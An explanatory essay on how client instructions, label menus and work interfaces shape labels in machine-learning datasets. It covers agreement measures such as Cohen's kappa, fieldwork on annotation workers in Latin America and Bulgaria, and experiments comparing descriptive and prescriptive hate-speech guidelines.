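# How annotation instructions and work interfaces shape the labels in machine-learning datasets

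## How a label is produced and how agreement is measured

Data annotation is the work of attaching labels to examples, such as "dog" to a photograph or "abusive" to a comment. Engineers use the labelled examples to train and test machine-learning models. Annotators are the people who supply the labels. Some work for specialised firms, and others take paid tasks one at a time on online platforms. Language models now do part of this work, and a model used this way is called a model annotator. The client is the company or research team that orders the labels and writes or approves the instructions.

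The ground truth for an example is the answer that the finished dataset treats as correct. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant a measurement made at ground level, and it suggests a fact that someone collected. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that a ground truth results from many decisions about whose knowledge counts, how to read an observation and which values to record, and that different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. Many of these decisions are made in designing the annotation instrument, which is everything that elicits a label: the instructions, the wording of the question, the fixed list of permitted answers (the label set), the screen layout and the order of the questions.

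### One post, from purpose to classifier

Suppose a social-media company wants software that finds hate speech. One of the posts it sends out for labelling reads: "Typical. These people ruin every street they move into." Annotators can answer "hate speech" or "not".

Before any annotator sees the post, the client has decided what the label is for. Deleting posts automatically and queuing them for a human moderator call for different tolerances of error, but a file of posts and labels doesn't record the purpose. Högberg and colleagues describe a project that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and trained a model that reached 74% accuracy. After the investigators regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser classes, a new model reached 92%. Which ground truth is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions.

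Next the client turns the purpose into rules. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of tweets in several languages, the researchers started from the platform's own policy definitions and built a coding scheme out of them. The guiding principles behind another dataset, in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), give an idea of what such rules look like. Demeaning language about a person or group typically counts as hateful. An explicit statement of hate counts too, unless it is clearly ironic. Slurs often indicate hate, and merely accusing someone else of being hateful does not. An annotator who thinks that such an accusation can itself be hateful has no way to record that view. (Some clients ask for exactly this, one rule applied by everybody, and some ask annotators for their own judgement.)

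Whoever designs the screen decides what the annotator sees and which answers are available. If the post appears without its thread, "these people" could be immigrants, students or the owners of holiday flats, and neither of the two buttons means "it depends who they are". The tweet study offered hate, offensive and neutral as answers, while the dataset with the four principles offered yes, no and "unclassifiable". The same post could therefore enter three datasets under three different labels even if everyone's opinion of it stayed the same. Högberg and colleagues show what happens when a label set has no room for doubt, using a popular benchmark dataset that classes mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its compilers put mushrooms of unknown edibility under "poisonous", which is sensible for people picking mushrooms to eat, but no record survives of which mushrooms those were.

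The client or an annotation firm chooses the people who label the data. The tweet study had 36 annotators, three for each combination of language and country. Three native speakers labelled every tweet independently, so the ground truth for each combination rests on three people's judgement. Only tweets labelled as hate were then assessed for violence, so a threatening tweet labelled "offensive" in the first round was not. Datasets usually omit the annotators' reasons and hesitations, and often any description of who the annotators were. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) reports that 78 of the hate-speech datasets it surveyed, more than half, give no annotator demographics.

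The client also decides whose answers to trust, often by using gold questions, which are items whose answers the client has fixed in advance. Annotators who miss too many can lose pay or access to further work. This catches people who click at random, but also people who read an item carefully and interpret it differently from the client. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found repeated accounts of annotators who guess what the client wants instead of using their own judgement, because a deviating answer may go unpaid. The answers they would otherwise have given are never recorded, so later analysis cannot recover them.

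Suppose two of the three annotators label the street post "hate speech" and the third labels it "not hate speech". Dataset creators usually combine such answers into one label by majority vote, which keeps the most frequent answer. *Web(er) of Hate* lists 48 datasets that use this method, 27 that bring in additional annotators, eight that settle disputes in meetings and nine that discard disputed items. Under majority vote the post becomes "hate speech", so in the file it looks the same as a post full of slurs on which all three annotators agreed.

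Finally, engineers train a classifier on pairs of text and label, and score it on posts that were labeled through the same process. If the classifier answers "not" to the street post, that counts as an error, weighted the same as missing a death threat. The third annotator's answer would count as an error too. Munir and colleagues see a newer arrangement spreading, in which a model proposes the label and a person only checks it. Their review found that people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, so the model may settle many labels before the annotator looks at the post.

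### Measuring agreement

Along with the labels, clients often publish a number for how well the annotators agreed. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same answer. The trouble, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, is that two people who both favour one answer will often coincide by luck. Agreement coefficients correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

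kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that the two disagree more often than chance would produce. Take 100 posts with these answers:

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Annotator A: no | 10 | 60 |

The annotators agree on 80 of the 100 posts (20 yes and 60 no), so observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator said yes 30 times and no 70 times. If both had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said yes on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the posts and both no on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, meaning the annotators achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 100 posts the estimate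 is imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.71, and James recommends publishing the interval with kappa.

Kappa also depends heavily on how common each answer is. Suppose hate speech is rare, and the two annotators both say yes to 2 posts, both say no to 88, and disagree on 10, with each saying yes to five of those. Observed agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement is now about 0.87, so kappa falls to 0.23. This makes it hard to compare a kappa from a dataset rich in abuse with one from an ordinary sample of posts, even if the annotators were equally careful.

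Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by using the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item. If three annotators split 2–1, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement and can be used when some answers are missing. On a rating scale, it can count small differences between ratings as less serious than large ones.

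All of these coefficients measure reliability, or consistency. They don't measure validity, which is whether the labels capture what the client meant to measure. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that annotators can agree perfectly while sharing the same misconception. Agreement is also easy to produce artificially. If the instructions say that a post naming no group is never hate speech, all three annotators will answer "not" to the post about the street. They will no longer split on posts like it, and kappa will probably go up, though nobody has learned anything about whether the post is hateful. A low coefficient is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from vague instructions, tired annotators, or a question on which reasonable people differ.

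### Three reasons for a split vote

The 2–1 vote on the street post has at least three possible explanations. The post may be ambiguous, because without the thread nobody can tell who "these people" are, and each annotator more or less guessed. All three may have taken it to be about immigrants but disagreed, perhaps because of different experiences, about whether such a sweeping insult amounts to hate. Or one of them may have been tired or misclicked, and would have answered differently a minute later.

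*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with invented examples in which two annotators judge the same remark twice. On "You're being ridiculous", the annotators hold different views: one says offensive both times, the other says not offensive both times, and each stands by the answer on later review. On "Oh, that's just perfect", both change their answers because the remark may or may not be sarcastic. On "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", one annotator makes a slip the first time and corrects it the second. In a messier case, an annotator agrees that sarcasm can be offensive but regularly fails to notice it, which produces labels that look just like a settled difference of opinion.

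Annotators from different backgrounds do label differently. Munir and colleagues cite a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members flagged many more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. But background alone predicts less than one might expect. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation comes from individuals reacting differently to particular items, more than from annotator characteristics or the items themselves.

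The three histories look the same in a dataset with one label per item, because each is stored as "hate speech". Keeping the vote count would show that the annotators disagreed but not why, since the split is 2–1 in all three cases. To find the cause, somebody has to go back to the annotators.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, measured how often annotators agree with their own earlier labels. They took 50 items from each of four language datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and had 16 people label them twice, two weeks apart. People matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time. On the items about offensive language, they matched their own answers 74.4% of the time and other people's 68.3% of the time, so they disagreed with their own earlier labels almost as often as with someone else's. Self-agreement is presumably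 higher on ordinary posts, which are easier to label. The researchers had hoped that comparing the two kinds of consistency would separate subjective items from ambiguous ones, but it didn't. When two postdoctoral researchers tried to name the cause of disagreement for each item, the kappa between them was 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for a task on what words refer to.

Asking annotators for their reasons seems to work better. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, wrote down why, and about two months later reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. They identified errors of their own on 188 of 500 items. The items were again ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed, but the result shows that a large amount of apparent disagreement can be error. Chew and colleagues have since fitted a statistical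 model to these data to separate the sources of disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) stresses that this separation has to be done on the individual answers, before anyone merges them. One annotator in that study named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, which is too few to tell a personal style of labelling from neglect.

Labels also vary with the method used to collect them. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) used two methods to collect labels for how 1,200 pairs of neighbouring sentences relate. People inserted a connecting word such as "consequently" in one method and wrote a question that one of the sentences answers in the other. Each method pushed people towards certain relations.

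### From a single truth to human label variation

For a long time, researchers assumed that every item had one correct answer, took disagreement as a sign of poor instructions or training, and judged a dataset by its agreement coefficient. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) criticized this view as a set of seven myths, the first of which was "one truth". Much of its evidence came from medical sentences in which annotators had to name the relation between two terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, used in patients with kidney failure, to a skin and organ disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell from the sentence which relation was correct.

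They especially criticized the habit of adding a rule whenever annotators disagree. In one news dataset, for example, the guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, annotators had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital when a sentence said she had come "here" to escape its chaos. They wrote that such rules remove disagreement by "perfuming the agreement scores". They also noted that most items in a dataset, often more than 90%, were each labelled by only one person. When they asked up to 30 people to label each of 30 sentences with a choice of 16 medical relations, the most popular answer overall was "other". Collecting one answer per sentence could not have revealed that the list did not fit the sentences.

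Aroyo and Welty make some claims that are stronger than their evidence. They say that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but they base this on work mostly about one kind of task. They also say that detailed guidelines do not improve quality, but the article supports this with well-chosen examples, not a side-by-side trial of long and short guidelines.

Plank (2022) made a more limited case in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* and supplied the term that many researchers now use. Human label variation is variation in annotation where more than one answer is defensible. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold, and distinguishes it from errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention. On this account, a single ground truth makes much more sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" than for "Is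 this comment toxic?". Plank's first recommendation is that dataset makers publish each annotator's answers separately, even if only for a small part of the data.

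## Categories fixed by the client: fieldwork in annotation firms and platforms

Plank recommends publishing every annotator's answers, but this preserves only the answers that the label set allowed. If the screen offers "male", "female" and "other", every published answer will be one of those three. Finding out who set these options and what annotators can do about a bad one takes fieldwork. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied both questions at one annotation firm in Argentina and on three online platforms with annotators in Venezuela.

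Between 2019 and 2021 the researchers gathered 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews: 41 with data workers, six with managers at outsourcing firms and eight with people at companies that order labels. The Argentine firm, called Alamo in the paper, employs about 400 young people from poor neighbourhoods in and around Buenos Aires. A researcher shadowed staff there and sat in on meetings, some with clients. The Venezuelan fieldwork took place online because of the pandemic, and the researchers signed up to the platforms and did tasks themselves. Tasksource mostly offered street scenes and other images to label, Workerhub offered images and text to sort, often for content moderation, and on Clickrating people rated search engine results.

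The paper's title borrows the word "dispositif" from the philosopher Michel Foucault. A dispositif is the whole arrangement of rules, habits, people and objects that makes one way of sorting the world look normal. Miceli and Posada argue that outsourced annotation is such an arrangement, and that it reproduces the client's view of the data in the dataset largely unchanged.

### From the product to the menu

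Annotation guidelines start from the client's product. Dean, an engineer at a computer vision company in Germany, told the researchers that guidelines come from turning a business requirement into a requirement for labels, because "the client is the king". He defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines". By that definition, an annotator who labels something real that the guidelines leave out adds noise to the data.

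A category can closely follow the client's business interests. In a task from a large social media company, annotators had to decide whether a post was "building awareness". A post praising a restaurant's food and karaoke counted, but one that merely mentioned eating there did not, nor did one mainly about the author's life. In ordinary English, the phrase might well describe a post about a friend's illness, but here it meant something close to unpaid advertising, which is presumably what the company wanted to find.

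The client then writes such decisions into the instructions as a list of categories, usually with definitions and examples. Many of the lists reflected a US perspective. "Foreign language" meant any language but English, and every example of a "mail truck" was a US Postal Service vehicle. In one task, annotators had to label the race of people in photographs, choosing exactly one of "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous". This list made no sense to many of the Latin American annotators. A white Argentine fits both "White" and "Latinx or Hispanic", and the closest label for a Black Venezuelan is "African American", which refers to people in the United States. Miceli and Posada interpret the list as an attempt to limit legal risk under US rules on protected groups. This is plausible, though they infer it from the categories themselves.

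Annotators could also be bound by a client's definition that contradicted what they saw. In one Workerhub task, annotators judged whether images were racist. One image showed cartoon figures in kippahs inside an oven while Pepe the Frog, a character common in far-right memes, watched from outside. The researchers considered it plainly antisemitic, but under the client's instructions this kind of content did not count as "racist". The client may have meant to catch antisemitism under another heading, but the label for this image would still be "not racist", and anyone who reuses the labels without the instructions cannot know about the exclusion. Gonzalo, who labelled posts for hate speech on the same platform, gave "kick the latinos out" as an example of a sentence that the client would not count as hateful but a Latino would read differently.

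Clickrating's instructions dealt with ambiguity more openly. People who tagged search queries learned that some have several meanings. "Apple", for example, could be a computer brand, a fruit or a music company. They had to consider only the "dominant or common" meanings unless they had a compelling reason to consider a minor one. Miceli and Posada object that the dominant meaning in the US may not be the dominant one in Latin America. If the search engine's users are American, though, the client needs the American meaning, and a Venezuelan annotator's own first association could be wrong. The label is then the annotator's guess about what American users usually mean, and the annotator may never have lived in the US.

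Annotators usually picked labels from a drop-down menu that held only the client's categories. On all three platforms they could neither change a label nor suggest a new one, though Clickrating let them comment on the search results they rated. Some commercial tools let project owners allow annotators to add labels, so the restriction isn't technically necessary. At Alamo, however, the researchers saw annotators help to write the categories in only one project. Jeff, a manager at a firm in Iraq, complained about a tool that had no option for letting annotators add labels. With such tools, a request for a missing category has to go up the hierarchy to the client.

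### What goes into "other"

A residual category is an option such as "other" or "ambiguous" that collects whatever the main labels do not cover. Most classification tasks on the platforms had two answers, and when the client added a third, it often covered less than its name suggests. In one task, annotators looked at a box drawn on a photograph and chose "male" or "female" for the face inside it, or "other" if the box contained no face. An annotator who couldn't tell, or who thought that neither word fitted the person, had no way to record that. Anyone who later counts the "other" labels to find people outside the two main categories will instead be counting boxes that were badly placed.

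The race task similarly restricted "Ambiguous" to cases where annotators could not identify the person's race. This rule covers a blurred photograph, but it doesn't obviously cover a person whose parents belong to two of the listed groups, or an annotator who rejects the list. Some clients did leave room for doubt. Another task, "Identify Racism", had an option for posts on which no judgement was possible.

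Long lists also leave things out. In the first version of one instruction document for street scenes, the label "pedestrian" covered people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge. An update added "pedestrian lying down" for people lying on benches and for people lying or sitting on the ground, so a person sitting on the pavement now counts as lying down. Whoever wrote the first version had evidently not thought of people who sleep in the street, and Miceli and Posada point out that such an omission could have fatal consequences. Unless someone revised the labels on earlier images, the same scene could also carry different labels depending on when an annotator labeled it.

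Clients revised their documents fairly often, sometimes because annotators could not do the work as instructed. In a task called "How dirty is this image/video", the client began sending videos while the instructions still described images. Annotators could not apply the instructions to videos, so the client had to add a part on video. A gap like this is easy to notice, but if annotators can apply a category they think is wrong, they keep producing labels and the client sees no sign of a problem.

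### Why annotators comply

A menu prevents annotators from adding new answers, but they can still choose one the client doesn't expect. Clients relied partly on written threats to prevent this. In the instructions for one rating task, the client told people that "we value your individual opinion" but ended with a warning that judges who gave low-quality responses would "be banned and not paid". The client doesn't explain in this passage how it would tell an unusual opinion from a poor answer. According to Miceli and Posada, "accurate" in such warnings means matching what the client believes to be true, and the platforms' software scores annotators by that standard.

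The annotators' circumstances made the threats effective. The Venezuelans earned an average of about 20 dollars a week and reported that their country's minimum wage was about one dollar a month. The platforms paid out only once a balance reached a threshold of between 5 and 12 dollars, so annotators who were banned before then lost money they had already earned. Olivia, who has diabetes and pays for insulin out of pocket, had no other income. Juan lost a Workerhub account without explanation and did not ask why, because he believed that any question in the platform's chat channel leads to a ban.

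Munir and colleagues' review also discusses this fear when comparing paid annotators with volunteers. Volunteers often label data that require specialist knowledge more accurately, which the review attributes to motivation, because volunteers care about the subject and have no pay to lose. However, volunteers also tend to choose subjects they know, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threat of losing pay.

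Annotators also helped one another comply with the instructions, which came in English or in faulty machine translation. Most of those interviewed knew little English, so members of online groups wrote guides in Spanish that explain the categories and give tips for avoiding a ban. These guides help annotators like Yolima, who labelled household scenes for Tasksource and made most mistakes with showers and taps because the client's list had other names for them. They are less useful to an annotator who understands the client's definition of racism and disagrees with it.

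The pressure was gentler at Alamo. Staff earned a regular wage ($1.70 an hour in 2019) and had won permanent employment by organising. The firm's written instructions contained no threats. Team leaders explained each project at a meeting for "criteria alignment", and reviewers corrected annotators who strayed from the criteria. Annotators raised doubts through the same people, and those doubts rarely reached the client. Alamo's largest client drafted its instructions with the firm's project managers and team leaders, who could therefore influence the categories, but the annotators took no part in that discussion.

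### Imposition or personal bias

Two years earlier, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, had drawn a broader conclusion from several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. They argue that in most cases the client's views override the annotators' own through instructions, briefings and rounds of review, whereas earlier research had mostly traced biased labels to the prejudices of individual annotators. They borrow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people then accept as natural.

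At an annotation firm in Sofia, where nearly all the workers were refugees from the Middle East, annotators labelled faces in what looked like ordinary phone photographs. They recorded each person's sex and age group, and chose an ethnicity from the list "Caucasian", "Chinese", "Indian", "Japanese", "Korean", "Latino" and "Afroamerican". None of these labels obviously fits the annotators, yet no annotator raised a question about the project. Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on a face to show the researcher how to tell whether a woman was over 65, and said, "Everything is clear!" Eva, the firm's founder, said of the clients that in case of doubt "we usually obey everything that they say".

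Miceli and colleagues call it naturalisation when people stop seeing the categories as somebody's choice. The idea is hard to refute, because imposition can explain both an annotator who grumbles and complies and one who finds the labels obvious. In the second case, the imposition is said to be so complete that the annotator no longer notices it. For labels such as "bus" and "motorcycle", a simpler explanation is that annotator and client agree. Agreement is a less convincing explanation when annotators read ethnicity off a face. To judge that case, one would want to know how often two annotators in Sofia gave the same face the same label, which the researchers did not measure.

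In one Buenos Aires project, a prospective client sent camera footage of a gas station and asked for a count of the vehicles by type, but did not supply the types. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched the first hour together and settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. The annotators then proposed adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and the analyst approved. The group wondered whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need their own class. Nati, the analyst, described the method as trying to guess "what the client would value the most". Miceli and Posada describe what seems to be the same project and report repeated discussions about which Spanish words for vehicles the client would consider "neutral" enough.

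So the client's preferences shaped the list even when the client had expressed hardly any. But the project was a trial in which several firms competed for a contract, so the annotators had reason to consider what the client would like. It can't show what they would write for a client who sincerely wanted their own view.

The two papers are less independent than they look, since Nati, Eva, Jeff and Dean appear in both, along with others from the Argentine firm. The papers also seem to attribute the same statement to different people. In the 2020 paper, Eva, a founder, says that the client's interpretation is usually the one that makes sense. In the 2022 paper, most workers at the outsourcing firm answer in nearly the same words, so it's hard to know who expressed this deference to the client.

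The researchers also did not choose their sites to be typical. For the earlier study they preferred firms to platforms partly because hierarchies are easier to see in firms, and they expected tensions over power to show more clearly among vulnerable workers. These reasons suit exploratory research but make it risky to generalise from the findings. In Sofia the founder proposed the interviewees, many of whom spoke limited English, and some answered through a colleague. In Venezuela the researchers made their first contacts through worker groups on Facebook and Discord, and those contacts led to others. All the Venezuelan interviewees had ties to such groups, where guides to the expected answers also circulate. People who work alone or who gave up are probably missing from the sample. Dean's company was not a direct client of any annotation firm in the 2020 study, so the evidence on how clients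 choose categories and the evidence on how annotators receive them come from different supply chains.

Neither paper measures the labels, which is the biggest gap. To compare the client's influence with annotators' personal bias, researchers would have to vary both. They could give the same photographs to annotators from different backgrounds, some with the client's menu and some with a blank field, and see which difference changes the labels more. Experiments on the wording of instructions do part of this. Other evidence suggests that annotators' backgrounds still matter when everyone has the same task, as when community members and students judged the Chicago tweets very differently. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. They list annotator identity as a separate source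 of problems, alongside error, ambiguity, impossibility and subjectivity.

Part of the claim that clients impose labels needs no experiment, however, because no annotator can apply a label that is missing from the menu. The client therefore decides which labels can appear in the data, and the fieldwork documents this well. How freely annotators can choose among those labels, and how much their personal views affect the choice, probably depends on how loosely the client has defined the labels. The fieldwork gives no good reason to rank either the client's influence or the annotators' views above the other across annotation as a whole.

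### One rule for everybody, and who may question it

Clients have good reason to want uniform answers. If half the annotators label an SUV as a car and the other half put it in a separate class, the model trains on contradictory labels for the same object. Eva blamed most labelling problems on people understanding a task differently, and seldom on laziness. Trainers at Tasksource told Cecilia, an annotator there, to "think like a machine", explaining that a self-driving car will learn to treat a police car as an ordinary car if annotators label it as one. Annotators often want firm rules too. Several in Buenos Aires and Sofia found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer classes, and some found the freedom of the gas station project overwhelming.

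*StarFlow* (2025), which presents a system that turns sketches of workflows into structured output, describes what consistent annotation can require. The vendor assigned 24 annotators in India. The work lasted three months, the first of which was a pilot with extensive feedback. Every annotation had to pass at least three stages of review, with adherence to the guidelines among the criteria. Someone who sketches a workflow normally means something definite by it, so little is lost when reviewers insist on one reading. If the annotators were labeling race or hate speech, the same procedure would remove differences in judgment that somebody may need to know about.

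Annotators can question a rule and still label consistently, as long as they all follow the same rule at any given time. The clients whom Miceli and Posada interviewed agreed that annotation firms cost more than platforms and deliver better data. They attributed the better data to stable teams and to direct contact with project managers, which lets clients act on feedback. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model that finds and outlines objects in images, describes this sort of contact. The research team met its annotation vendor every week, answered questions about ambiguous cases in a shared spreadsheet and frequently updated the guidelines to cover new ones. An annotator's question could therefore change the rules, but it had to reach the research team through the vendor, and the team's stated aim was to align the vendor with "our desired output".

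Annotators for *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of how online texts advocate, oppose, help or harm the people and topics they mention, had more say in what their rating scales meant. The researchers hired four temporary workers for eight weeks at 15 dollars an hour, choosing people who could explain their reasoning clearly in an interview. In group sessions, the four refined the definitions of the concepts with the researchers and worked through difficult cases. Outside the sessions, they scored highlighted passages on fixed scales, so the interface was about as closed as those in Venezuela. Refining definitions this way would be much harder with thousands of strangers who earn a few cents per task and never speak to the client.

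A right of appeal is a weaker protection, because an annotator can win an appeal and recover a rating without any change to the guideline behind the dispute. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences between language-model answers, describes the terms at one of its vendors, Translated. Annotators there can reach a human representative and appeal against bad reviews, low ratings or disciplinary measures, none of which Juan could do.

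Reports from annotators in the United States suggest that many lack even this. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% found the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear. Of those surveyed, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of the suspended workers were not paid during the suspension. One former annotator for the platform Outlier waited three months before a sympathetic manager stepped in, and until then had received only what looked like an automated reply from support.

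In another account, a former Outlier annotator describes projects that "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". A reviewer without this person's expertise in business had marked down their answer. Managers often discouraged appeals in such cases and advised people to submit more good work to raise their average. A fact checker in Florida had seen three or four revisions of the same instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of the work that clients can't use. That is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right, clients who make it risky for annotators to ask questions end up with more unusable data.

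Time limits also discourage questions. Of the respondents who had to meet an average time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work, and over 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for that reason. The client cannot tell from a skipped task whether the annotator was slow, confused or unwilling to use the categories.

The survey probably over-represents people with grievances, because its organisers tested the questions on union members and recruited through social media and worker networks. Its percentages cover pay, suspensions and clarity, not how often workers disputed a category. Still, the respondents worked in the United States for a median of 15 dollars an hour, in a very different economy from Venezuela's in 2021, and several describe the same unexplained suspensions and reluctance to complain.

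## Definitions and examples in written instructions

The instruction documents that Miceli and Posada collected contain definitions and examples of each category, but fieldwork can't show how much either changes the labels. To measure this, researchers have given different instructions to comparable groups of annotators and compared their labels.

### From a definition to a verdict on one post

To apply a definition, annotators must first turn it into questions they can answer. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of instructing people who label hate speech. Under one of their definitions, a post is hate speech if it is both abusive and targeted at a protected group or at people for belonging to one.

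Two careful annotators can both follow the definition and still give opposite answers about the post in the earlier hate-speech example, "Typical. These people ruin every street they move into." They could disagree about whether it is abusive, because it contains no slur or threat but blames a whole group for ruining places. They could also disagree about whether it targets a protected group, because readers can't tell from the post who "these people" are.

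More detailed instructions remove these choices. If the client tells annotators that a post naming no group is never hate speech, they will all answer "not hate speech". If the client instead tells them to treat sweeping negative claims as abusive and to assume that any unnamed group is a protected one, they will all answer "hate speech", even though their opinions of the post are the same.

Examples narrow the task further, because any example has features that aren't in the definition. Suppose the client illustrates hate speech with "They are turning our town into a slum." An annotator who sees the street post next will probably notice the resemblance and answer "hate speech" without going back to the two-part test. If instead every example of hate speech contained a slur, the annotator might conclude that posts without slurs are acceptable, although the definition doesn't require a slur.

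Real moderation rules can depend on very small differences. *Annotating linguistic features of extreme narratives* describes rules under which "migrants are filthy" may stay online but moderators delete "migrants are filth". Migrants are only a "quasi-protected category" under these rules, so users may express disgust at them in some circumstances, but "migrants are filth" repeats an established racist metaphor. Moderators also delete "All English people are dirty", because it condemns people by nationality. Hardly anyone would reach these three verdicts from a general definition of hate speech. The street post contains no established racist metaphor, so it might well stay online even if it named migrants.

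A short official definition seems to change people's answers without making them agree more. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. People who saw the rule wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets from Twitter, against 17.6% in the other group. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, stayed between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The rule prohibits attacking people for their national origin, among other things, but leaves readers to decide whether a sentence like "the refugees will live off our money" is an attack.

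### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two aims that clients often mix. In descriptive annotation, the client encourages annotators to use their own judgement, so the dataset works like a survey of their beliefs. A researcher who studies how people perceive hate speech needs this kind of data. In prescriptive annotation, the client writes one belief into the guidelines and asks all annotators to apply it, which is what an engineer needs to enforce a platform's policy.

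A project's aim also affects practical choices. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) suggests a looser definition with fewer criteria for descriptive projects. *Web(er) of Hate* recommends small, selected groups of annotators for prescriptive work and larger, more diverse crowds for descriptive work.

In a prescriptive project, a split vote suggests that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the client can correct either. In a descriptive project, the split may be what the client wanted to find out. Many datasets fit neither description. Annotators for one older hate-speech dataset received 11 detailed criteria, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. Annotators had to decide for themselves what was problematic, so their labels mix the client's rules with their own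 opinions in unknown proportions.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, in the same order.

| Group | Question | Supporting material | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
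| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | The two-part definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group agreed no better than the people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets divided them. People who are asked to apply "criteria" but given only one sentence of them seem to fall back on their own views. A client who used the control group's instructions could easily believe that the labels reflect a common standard.

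The tweets were unusually hard because the researchers chose only those from an existing dataset that had split the original three annotators 2–1. With more obvious cases in the sample, the descriptive group would have agreed more often and the guidelines would have made less difference. The experiment also didn't test the parts of the guidelines separately, so the gain could come from the rules for difficult cases, the examples or both.

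The increase in kappa to 0.78 measures how well the 20 people in the prescriptive group complied with their guidelines, not how well they recognised hate speech. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups held similar views to begin with, and the researchers had told this group to disregard its own feelings about the posts. Kappa also doesn't depend on which answer people agree on, so it would still have been 0.78 if the researchers had reversed every verdict in the guidelines and the annotators had followed them just as faithfully. Röttger and colleagues claim only that detailed guidelines can get annotators to apply a specified belief. They report how far each group agreed but not how many posts it called hateful, so readers can't tell whether the guidelines made the labels stricter or more lenient.

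### When more detail does not help

Two recent experiments suggest that longer instructions are not enough to raise agreement. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) varied the content and length of definitions independently. Each of 354 participants in the United States rated six news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind of bias, participants received one of three definitions in a short or a long version. The long version added explanation and examples but defined the same concept.

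The content of a definition affected ratings more than its length did. For linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides or shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. All three are established definitions of the term, so three research teams could publish datasets of "linguistic bias" that measure different things. The effects were much smaller for political bias and missing context. Length made a detectable difference only for linguistic bias, where long definitions raised the average from 3.24 to 3.50.

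Even people given the same definition agreed little, with an alpha of 0.39 overall (0.40 for the long definitions and 0.35 for the short). This is compatible with the hate-speech experiment because Wessel and colleagues deliberately left rules for difficult cases out of the long definitions, which explained bias better but did not settle disputed articles. They also asked participants whether an article was biased "in my opinion", which invites personal judgement.

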